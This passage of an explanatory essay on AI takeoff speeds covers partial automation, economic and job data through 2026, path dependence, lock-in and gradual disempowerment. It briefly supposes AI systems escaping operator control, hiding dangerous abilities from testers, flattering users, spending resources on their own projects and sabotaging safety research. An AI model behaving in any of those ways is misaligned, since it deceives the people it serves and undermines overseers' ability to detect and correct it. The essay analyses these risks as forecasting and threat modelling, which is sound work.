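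Progress on an open problem looks even more abrupt, because nobody records partial progress until there is a proof. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which AI constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that a solution can become infinite within a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A steady index is compatible with such results, but nobody could have used it to predict which problem would be solved or when.

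The same reasoning applies to dangerous abilities. An AI's chance of escaping its operators' control could go from negligible to high within a year while the index stayed on its trend line. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that smooth progress can have a sudden effect. But the formula also implies a period in which the AI succeeds one time in a hundred and then one time in twenty, so people would get some warning if they tested for that ability often and the AI did not hide it.

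### Between AGI and superintelligence

Even if AGI arrives suddenly, important stages may follow it. Genewein and colleagues use "superintelligence" for a system more capable than a large organisation of people, which is a higher standard than beating the best individuals. An AI that outperformed every scientist but not a major research institute would lie between AGI and superintelligence. Some of the stages they describe therefore result from how they define superintelligence.

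They discuss four routes from one to the other, which could operate together:

- running AGI with much more computing power
- finding a new kind of AI
- combining many AGIs into a collective
- using AI to improve AI

How long the first route would take depends on how much additional computing power improves AI. The report estimates that each year hardware improves by a factor of 1.5, spending on it grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3. Together these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which the researchers round down to 10. I. J. Good guessed that doubling the cost of a human-level machine would probably make it ultraintelligent. If he was right, the stage of human-level AI would last less than four months, the time effective computing power takes to double at that rate. If every noticeable gain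 instead needs ten times as much computing power, there will be only one a year.

Present data do not show which of these cases is right, because the answer depends on how progress is measured. Epoch AI's index rises by a fixed amount each year while computing power multiplies, which looks like diminishing returns. The length of tasks AI can complete shows no such pattern, since it multiplies along with computing power.

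AI that improves AI could shorten every stage. If the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in nature normally meets limits long before that point, but they do not know where the limits are for AI research. METR examined this question at Anthropic in October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. Its conclusion covers one company, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

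If the first AGI is very expensive, there could be a stage when only governments and very rich companies can use it, and only for their most valuable work. Genewein and colleagues conservatively expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall by a factor of at least four a year, so work that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years. If the first AGI cost 1,000 times as much as the people it could replace, it would cost the same as them after about five years at that rate, or in under three if costs fell 13-fold a year.

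Genewein and colleagues suggest that if progress keeps accelerating, people should perhaps expect a series of transformative changes instead of a single one when AGI arrives. AGI would then itself be an intermediate technology, though it would have little time to spread if that stage lasted three months.

### What would change each side's mind

The gradualists have made the more testable prediction. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data from before GPT-6 Astra, reaches about 168 in mid-November 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. A score near 196 then would be two years ahead of the line and very hard for Christiano to explain. AI Impacts says it would also expect more jumps if recent AI had made a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been working hard to improve, or if a quantitative model of AI research predicted very fast growth.

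Byrnes would have reason to reconsider if the brain-like AI he expects appeared in a crude and expensive form, did useful work for several years, and remained well short of superintelligence. Yudkowsky's version of the argument would be much weaker if AI did nearly all AI research for several years and progress stayed at about its present rate. Even a large jump in test scores would not count against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, which is about AI's effects.

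## How much partly capable AI has changed by the end of 2026

AI's abilities have improved fairly steadily, but that alone does not determine how much effect AI has before it can do everything. Most jobs combine work that AI can do with work that it can't, so the effect of a partly capable AI depends on what happens to the rest of the job.

### Automating part of a job

Suppose AI takes over a share f of a job, instantly and at no cost. People still have to do the remaining 1 − f, so the most the job can speed up is

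speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the job makes it twice as fast, automating 90 per cent makes it 10 times as fast, and automating 99 per cent makes it 100 times as fast. The gain is smaller if people have to wait for the AI or check its work. If AI does a share f of the job s times as fast as people, the whole job becomes 1 / (1 − f + f/s) times as fast. For example, an AI that does half the job at three times human speed makes the whole job 1.5 times as fast.

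Christiano's side can cite the beginning of this curve, where an AI that does only half of the world's work is a long way from AGI but could double what everyone produces. Yudkowsky's side can cite the end, because going from 90 to 99 per cent adds far more speed than all the automation before it, and automating the last 1 per cent removes the limit. Both sides can use the curve because it doesn't show when AI will reach each level of automation, and neither does Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions.

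The formula also assumes that people move to the work that remains. A company that automates half its work but can't find more customers will produce the same amount with half the staff.

### Davidson's model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) tried to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority.

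The simple formula assumes that every task is needed in a fixed amount, but people can often use more of whatever has become cheap. An architect who gets drawings for free might make fifty designs for a client instead of two, and produce a better building with the same number of meetings. Davidson accounts for this with a standard economic model, in which a parameter, ρ, describes how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. A very negative ρ gives the simple formula. If ρ is zero or higher, no task can hold back the rest indefinitely. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson chose −0.5, based on the most similar cases economists have studied.

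The simplest version of such a model has equally important tasks, a fixed number of workers and unlimited AI. Its maximum gain is (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1), which equals 1/(1 − f)³ when ρ = −0.5.

| Share of tasks automated | Maximum gain, fixed proportions | Maximum gain, ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1,000,000 times |

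So a modest amount of substitution makes partial automation much more powerful. Davidson's own results don't come near the larger figures, because his model limits the number of AI copies to what the available chips can run, and because research gets harder as it advances.

Davidson guessed that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective computing power as training one able to do 20 per cent of them. Under his best guesses, crossing that gap takes about 12 years with human investment alone, but about five when partly capable AI helps to design chips, improve algorithms and enlarge the economy. Allowing for uncertainty, including the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work, lowers the median to about three years. His personal estimate was also three years, with a 10 per cent chance of less than four months and a 10 per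 cent chance of more than twenty years.

Progress in this model is continuous but very steep, which is why Astral Codex Ten compared it to the slope of Mount Everest. The acceleration disappears if tasks that AI can't do hold up research severely enough, or if extra researchers add very little to one another's work. Davidson also left out most of the delay between developing an AI and putting it to use, so his three years describe what AI could do, and its actual effects may come much later.

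### Output and productivity

World output shows no sign of a takeoff. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives growth of 3.5 per cent in 2025 and an expected 3.1 per cent in 2026, while Christiano's four-year doubling would require about 19 per cent a year. A war and an oil shock slowed growth in 2026, and IMF economists think the AI boom offset some of the damage. The total therefore doesn't show how much AI added, but AI cannot have added anywhere near the 16 percentage points that separate 2026's expected growth from 19 per cent.

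American productivity figures are stronger. Output per hour worked rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent in the twelve years before, but that period of faster growth began three years before ChatGPT was released. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues think that older causes probably explain the improvement and that AI's effect on total productivity has been small.

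Industry data support the same conclusion. The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that the weakest industries, which together produce about 64 per cent of the economy's value, made no net contribution to the productivity gains since 2022. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found faster productivity growth in industries that use more AI, but this explained little of the overall change.

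Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is more optimistic, and thinks that the kind of delay that followed steam and computers is already ending for AI. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports that in early 2026 he said America was entering a "harvest phase" and put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 per cent. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) put it at about 1.9 per cent, slightly below the long-run average. Mint also cited research from the San Francisco Fed that found almost no underlying gain after excluding the effect of investment. Brynjolfsson may still be right about what comes next, but these estimates differ too much to show that the delay is ending.

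The effect may be small because people use AI for so few of their working hours. Realtid's *AI ökar tempot* reports estimates that 41 per cent of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but in just under 6 per cent of working hours. Even if AI had reduced those hours to nothing, the formula would allow a one-off gain of only about 6 per cent. This measure misses work that AI does entirely alone, since that work takes up no working hours. The omission matters more now that companies use AI agents than it did in 2025.

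AI has affected the economy much more visibly through the construction of data centres. *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) reported estimates of this construction's share of American growth in 2025 that ranged from 92 per cent to zero, mainly because economists disagreed about how to treat imported chips. According to Axios, Federal Reserve economists calculated that AI spending added about 0.75 percentage points to growth in late 2025, while net imports of equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. This spending is a response to what investors expect AI to do. It would raise output for a while even if AI never did any useful work, so it can't show that partly capable AI is productive.

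### Revenue

What customers pay is better evidence, because they are paying for what AI does now. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Later reports put OpenAI's rate higher, until *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected it to $50 billion in October. Anthropic's rate reached $81 billion at the end of that month, but this figure is extrapolated from about a month of sales, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic's recorded revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion.

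The two rates add up to $131 billion a year, slightly more than a thousandth of world output. The sum is rough because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter. At that quarterly rate, its revenue would still more than quadruple in a year.

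Davidson estimated that AI that had automated 1 per cent of cognitive tasks would add about $500 billion a year to world output. You and Bye cite an estimate that customers pay nearly $200 billion a year for all generative AI. If AI adds about as much to output as customers pay for it, it has automated 0.4 per cent of cognitive tasks, and if it adds five times as much, 2 per cent. Both figures are far below Davidson's starting point of 20 per cent, but they measure use, while his 20 per cent refers to the tasks companies could automate within a year if they tried. Nobody has measured that share, so AI may already be past 20 per cent by his definition while adding less to output than he expected from automating 2 per cent.

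You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal the present world economy in about six years. They don't treat this as a forecast, and conclude that either growth will slow before then or AI will dramatically reshape the economy. Revenue is still about a hundredth of the level that would have made Christiano confident of a slow takeoff. It has been growing at least threefold a year, roughly the rate that separates slow takeoffs from fast ones in his test. So far, the revenue figures fit a takeoff in which technology advances gradually but output rises abruptly.

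### Jobs

The best-known evidence on employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used monthly payroll data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to follow workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the August 2026 update, reported in The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026), employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed 40 per cent of jobs and grew by 10 per cent in the rest, a relative gap of 19 per cent. The fall came mostly from companies hiring fewer beginners. Across all ages, exposure made little or no difference to employment.

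The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026) lists their reservations: the gap shrinks when they account for education, some trends began before generative AI spread, and national surveys show smaller differences. Other evidence points towards AI, since the gap remains when they exclude technology companies and kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the same damage in a government survey of households. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026, or rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding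 to unemployment. If this is happening, partly capable AI is changing which careers young people can start, but not enough to affect the total number of jobs.

### Trials at work and in laboratories

Controlled trials can separate the effect of AI from everything else in the economy. In an experiment published in 2023, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave professionals short writing tasks, and those with access to ChatGPT took about 40 per cent less time and did better work. Results on longer work have been less encouraging. In 2025 METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 real tasks in software projects that 16 experienced developers knew well. The developers took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved enormously since, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the developers' mistaken belief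 is still a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

That caution applies to the largest recent survey of scientists, *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026). The 637 researchers surveyed, in the United States and Britain, said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 45-hour week, that would let them do at most 18 per cent more work. About 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said that it had shrunk. As in the partial-automation formula, ideas became easier to produce but experiments did not become easier to run, so untested ideas accumulated.

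Mathematics has changed far more, because almost nothing in it has to wait for an experiment. Proving a theorem is close to a job in which f equals 1, since AI can find the proof and a computer can check it. Carollo and colleagues cite AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem can't be solved much faster than by brute force. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained that many other results had assumed the hypothesis and so lost their support. Researchers posted simpler proofs of the refutation within days. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

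AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and experimental science. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, but writing code is only part of the work. If it takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI does nine tenths of it for nothing, the research goes about 1.6 times as fast. (The 40 per cent is invented for the example.)

AI has also begun to do some of the rest. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Choosing what to work on is harder for AI. In another study that month, Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between pairs of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people and 50 per cent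 for guessing. As long as people have to make such choices, the need for their judgement limits how much automating everything else can achieve.

### Security and politics

An attacker may need only one dangerous ability. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* concludes that the first society-wide risks should come from AI that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in the others.

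Cyberattacks in the autumn of 2026 partly support this. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September as attackers used AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Nippon.com reported that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, after fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the earlier rate, though it is not clear how many of the breaches involved AI. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that ordinary good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. The AI involved was therefore far from superhuman, but it still caused harm by lowering the cost of familiar attacks.

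In a more serious case, two private companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, announced jointly on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, withheld their methods, and said the public faced no immediate threat. Both also brought forward their own move to newer standards. Nobody has used these discoveries to decisive effect, but they are the clearest example so far of the advantage that Drexler expected AI to give skilled people.

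American politics also changed. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses and on electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Writers at Transformer thought that AI had decided few votes outside some local races, but that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Voters were reacting partly to what AI had done and partly to what they expected it to do, which may be why politics changed before the employment statistics did.

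### What each view can claim

By the end of 2026, AI has noticeably changed mathematics, security and politics, but not economic output or total employment. It makes sense that these areas changed first if AI is held back by the work around it. A proof or a cyberattack can succeed with almost no help from anyone else, while a hospital or an insurance company has to change many things at once to benefit from AI.

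The economic record supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The AI industry is growing rapidly but has had only a small effect on productivity, as they would expect from a technology that spreads as slowly as electricity did. The security record supports them less, because slow adoption has protected nobody there. Wall Street forecasts in The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026) are compatible with their view. They put American growth at 1.9 to 2.5 per cent in 2027, with no faster loss of jobs to AI before 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor would find it very hard to explain productivity growth of 4 or 5 per cent for several years across most industries.

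Christiano was right that AI would be conspicuous well before it was overwhelming, and an intelligence explosion could now hardly go unnoticed, as in the "silent" one described at Forethought. But he also expected very fast economic growth before superintelligence, which hasn't begun and which current models may not be able to produce. Economists at the bank BMO report that most private forecasters expect generative AI to add 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, and that even Anthropic's estimate is only 1.0 to 1.2. If AI takes over nearly all AI research while the world economy is still growing by 3 per cent, his prediction about output will probably have failed, even if the technology improved smoothly.

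The strong version of Yudkowsky's premise, that AI changes almost nothing until the end, fits poorly with the record, although his forecast of ordinary economic growth has held up well. The weak version is that AI's earlier effects won't change who builds superintelligence or how. Nothing that happened in 2025 and 2026 contradicts this, because AI can speed up proofs and anger voters while the same few companies go on to build superintelligence in the same way. It would be evidence against him if the effects of weaker AI led a government to stop those companies by law or take over their work.

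## How early technologies would shape what comes later

Whether Yudkowsky is right to discount AI's earlier effects depends partly on how long those effects last. Some end when the conditions that caused them end, but others persist through path dependence.

### Arthur's urn

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out much of the theory in the 1980s. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he studied choices between technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. He found that nobody can predict the winner from supply and demand alone, and that rational individual choices can add up to an inefficient result.

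An urn with one red ball and one blue ball is the usual illustration. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but the early draws largely determine where. When the urn contains r red and b blue balls,

expected final share of red = r / (r + b)

standard deviation = √( rb / ((r + b)² (r + b + 1)) )

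At the start, red's expected final share is 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 29 points, since every final share is equally likely. If 8 of the first 10 draws are red, the urn contains 9 red balls and 3 blue ones. Red's expected final share is then 75 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 points, and red has about a 97 per cent chance of ending in the majority. Later draws matter much less. A red ball on the first draw raises the expected share by 17 points, whereas one more red ball after 80 reds in 100 draws raises it by only 0.2 points.

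*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models how people with different preferences choose between technologies. The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a simple version in which each person gets 10 points from their favourite technology and 8 from its rival, plus a tenth of a point for every earlier adopter of the technology they choose. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone chooses it, including people who would otherwise prefer the rival. If the two kinds of people arrive at random in equal numbers, one technology gains this lead after about 440 adopters on average, and it can be either one.

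The better technology can also lose. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 points at first and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast with use. Everyone chooses A, which is worth 19 points after 90 adoptions. B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that B's owner could foresee this and sell at a loss for a while. With these numbers, the owner would have to subsidise only the first 20 customers. They concluded that a worse technology rarely persists if replacing it would be worth the cost. Puffert accepts that foresight and cooperation can prevent bad outcomes, but notes that people can seldom foresee much about a new technology in an untested market.

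### The dispute over keyboards and reactors

Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the best-known example of an early technology shaping what came later. He argued that typing schools happened to teach eight-finger typing on QWERTY machines first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and new typists learned QWERTY because offices had those machines.

Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments that seemed to show the Dvorak keyboard was far superior to QWERTY were dubious. The studies they trusted put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10 per cent. According to Puffert, their argument that retraining everyone would cost more than it was worth still stands. QWERTY is therefore fairly good evidence that the effects of an early accident can last, but poor evidence that they do much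 harm.

Most nuclear power reactors use ordinary water as a coolant, though *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) reports that people consider this design inferior to others. American engineers adapted it from submarines, and the government rushed it into civilian use during the Cold War to show that nuclear technology had peaceful purposes. After that, engineers' experience with the design made it the sensible choice for each new plant. Yet in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

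The buyers could hardly have used the foresight that Liebowitz and Margolis propose as a remedy. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) found that American utilities had ordered most of their existing plants before anyone knew what the earliest ones actually cost to build and run.

How much the world lost is still uncertain, because nobody developed the alternative reactor designs as thoroughly. Breakthrough Journal cites Admiral Rickover's joke that a reactor still under study is always small, cheap and quick to build, while one under construction is large, expensive and late.

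Britain's coal wagons are a less famous case but better evidence of a costly mistake. In the mid-twentieth century, the railways were still carrying coal in tiny, antiquated wagons. Puffert cites an estimate that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the law protected the collieries and others who owned the old wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most of those wagons were gone. The problem disappeared soon after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, because a single owner could change everything at once.

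### What weaker AI could leave behind

Early AI could most obviously redistribute money, computing power and armed force. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries before AI starts to accelerate research dramatically. An early lead could matter more as progress speeds up. A six-month lead would make a company's AI about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if AI's abilities double every year, but 64 times as capable if they double every month.

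Laws made for early technologies could also carry over to later ones. A court that decides who is liable when an AI agent signs a bad contract may be thinking of an agent that books flights, but its ruling would also be the starting point for cases about agents that run companies. The rules on coal wagons similarly became a burden once circumstances changed. MacAskill and Moorhouse think some agreements, such as one to share power after AGI, are feasible only if people start working on them beforehand. That seems right, since a country that had already won the race to AGI would have little reason to share power.

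Later systems may also inherit technical standards. The width of most of the world's railway track, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from a horse-drawn coal tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. Most engineers have since preferred a wider track. Stephenson's rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and might have changed railways everywhere if they had won.

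Jedlička (2026) says in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the Gauge Act of 1846 settled Britain's railway gauge, but according to Puffert the Great Western Railway kept its broad gauge until 1892. Jedlička expects early AI to leave similar "foundational imprints". Decisions about training data, safety rules and whether to publish a model could affect later models, partly because developers often train new models on the output of old ones. Some Chinese models already refuse politically sensitive questions, probably because of government rules, and their successors could inherit this behavior.

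Public attitudes can last for decades after an accident or a disappointment. AI Impacts' *Nuclear power* estimates that some countries accept net costs of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of deaths, to avoid nuclear power. An early AI disaster might likewise turn voters against later systems that are far more capable and possibly safer. Early benefits could have the opposite effect, because with each year that AI is useful and nothing terrible happens, warnings become less believable and more people come to depend on AI for their income.

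Jedlička adds that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank by making its customers rush to withdraw their money. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social break caused by the expectation that superintelligence is approaching. It could happen even if superintelligence never arrives. American voters' opposition to data centres in November 2026 was a mild example of such a reaction.

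The quality of shared knowledge matters most when decisions have to be quick. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers could help in a crisis like that, but only if leaders already knew which ones to trust. People who had spent the previous ten years with assistants that flattered and misled them would be worse off than people with no advisers at all.

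Safety research done with weaker AI may have the most direct effect on superintelligence. In an early example from 2026, agents at Anthropic reduced deception in small models. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that if AI systems are trustworthy enough to make progress on safety, their successors will be more trustworthy and make more progress, but if they are not, they may sabotage the work or not care about it. A small difference in trustworthiness between the first systems could therefore become a very large one in later systems.

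### Whether a decisive technology would erase these effects

Superintelligence might undo the arrangements that early technologies leave behind. Railway companies kept Stephenson's gauge because converting track is expensive and no company wanted to convert before its neighbours did. Coal wagons stayed in use for similar reasons until one owner took charge. A superintelligence could make new equipment very cheap, and could coordinate a change among millions of people or ignore their wishes. It would therefore remove the main obstacles to changing economic arrangements.

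Fast growth would also shrink any advantage that does not grow with the economy. A fixed sum of money halves relative to total output each time output doubles, so after ten doublings its relative value is about a thousandth of what it was. Ten doublings take about 150 years at today's rate of growth, but could take ten months in Hanson's economy of brain emulations.

Some advantages, however, grow with the economy. An investor whose wealth doubles whenever the economy does will keep the same share for ever. Even if the investor's wealth grows only 1.9-fold each time the economy doubles, the share after ten doublings is still 60 per cent of what it was. Repeated halving is therefore a good reason to expect that savings in cash, or a factory that nobody expands, will become irrelevant, but a much weaker reason to expect this of ownership of AI companies or of an army that AI keeps improving.

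In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill answers what he calls the "wash out" objection, the general worry that effects fade over time. He accepts that history so far has constantly changed, but compares it to a ball on a roulette wheel, which moves unpredictably and then stays in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they die, cannot choose their successors' values, and face rebellions, rivals and new inventions. Advanced technology could remove each of these limits. People might live indefinitely, design the minds that come after them, and eventually run out of important things to invent.

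MacAskill's most detailed example is a constitution that an AGI enforces. A government that dominates the world, or a group of allied governments, trains an AGI to understand and want to uphold the constitution. It then makes every police and military robot obey the constitution and stores copies of the AGI in several places. If the working versions seem to drift from their purpose, officials can load the original and compare. MacAskill likens this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

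A group would not need all this technology at the start. Suppose a world government can make itself secure for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Ten such stages would last 10,230 years. If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in every stage, the government has about a 35 per cent chance of surviving all ten. If that chance starts at 10 per cent and halves with each stage, its chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent. MacAskill's argument therefore requires the risk in each stage to fall quickly, in addition to the stages getting longer.

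MacAskill takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world is locked in when uncertainty about how it will eventually turn out has fallen sharply, even if it is still changing. The urn's contents, for example, continue to change after ten draws, but the urn is already partly locked in. MacAskill expects this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty about how good the future will be, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

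He also points out that people who worry about an AI takeover cannot easily use the objection. An AI that took over would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks the takeover would be bad in the long run is judging one lasting civilisation to be worse than another. Someone who can make that judgement has no obvious reason not to compare a future dominated by America with one dominated by China.

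If superintelligence obeys its owners, the distribution of money and force is likely to have the most lasting effects, because it would largely determine who those owners are. Laws and moral attitudes could last if the owners build them into their AI. Technical standards are probably the least durable, since a much richer society could replace them cheaply. If superintelligence obeys nobody, most human arrangements will matter only if the AI happens to value them. Earlier safety research could determine which of these two cases occurs.

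An early change can also have lasting effects even if it is later undone. Suppose a law delays the leading laboratory by six months, so a rival builds superintelligence first, and the new rulers abolish every old law. That law would still have determined who the rulers were. So even if superintelligence replaces everything that came before, Yudkowsky still has to show that earlier technologies would not affect who builds it or what goals it has.

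### Gradual disempowerment

AI might also transform the world permanently without a decisive invention. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* how steadily improving AI could remove human influence without a sudden takeover. They argue that this could happen even if no AI sought power and every AI did exactly what its designer intended.

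People have influence over companies, governments and culture partly because all three need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture that left its members unable to work would not last long. As AI does more of the work, this need disappears. Suppose wages provide four fifths of a government's revenue. A general strike would then threaten most of its income. If taxes on AI companies have reduced that share to a twentieth, the government could sit out the strike. (The shares are invented for the example.)

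Each loss makes the others worse. A government that does not depend on its citizens has less reason to represent them, and could use AI to influence what they believe. Citizens would then find it harder to organise and could do less to stop companies from replacing them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be global and permanent, and think it could end in extinction because people need a lot of resources to live well. They say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

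*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose power this way, but doubts that everybody would. If AI does all the work and earns only enough to pay for the computers it runs on, the remaining income goes to the human owners of capital, who would also decide what culture to pay for. A few dozen people would probably control the leading companies and governments. If their AI told them the truth, they could find out they were about to lose power and agree to stop. The essay estimates that all humans losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

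This is a strong reply to the claim about all humans, but it offers little reassurance to anyone outside the few dozen. It may also assume too much about those few dozen. Leaders who know that a race is dangerous can still fail to agree on who should give up what, and some might happily accept a century of wealth even if their machines ruled afterward.

The essay also tries to give a more convincing version of the danger. In this version, there are about twenty leading AI companies, and AI systems don't seek power but don't fully serve their users either. Customers come to prefer flattering AI. They decide that it is fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects, and they see people who object as a threat to their status. The objectors use AI less and fall behind. If they start with half of all wealth, and theirs grows by 10 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 20 per cent,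 they will have about 15 per cent of the total after twenty years.

Jedlička criticises the theory for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe people as passive and include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In his view, mass unemployment would more likely produce an organised movement against AI, and that movement could clash with people whose jobs and investments depend on the technology. English textile workers known as Luddites broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide outcome less likely.

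His examples show that people will probably resist, but not that they will succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. Strikes also depend on employers needing the strikers. The writers had that advantage in 2023, but workers whom AI had already replaced would not have it.

The same difficulty affects the advice in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* to leave most of this problem until later. The essay argues that because the change would be gradual, people will understand it better once it has begun and can use powerful AI to respond. Their understanding probably will improve, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, they will also have less power to act on it, so rules made while governments still need their citizens could be worth more than better rules proposed afterwards.

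### Whether a slower path is safer

Most people in this debate think a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one because it leaves more time to notice and correct mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that technology can speed up far more than human thought, elections or court cases, so living through progress at ten times the usual rate would be like living through ordinary progress while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A slower path also lets researchers test their methods on weaker systems before they have to rely on those methods.

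A slow path contains more steps, and each carries some risk. Suppose a single leap to superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a gradual path has 50 steps with a 1 per cent chance each. The gradual path's total risk is then almost 40 per cent, about twice that of the leap. If people learn enough from each step to cut the next one's risk by a twentieth, the total falls to 17 per cent, slightly below that of the leap. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the extra time helps only if people learn from it.

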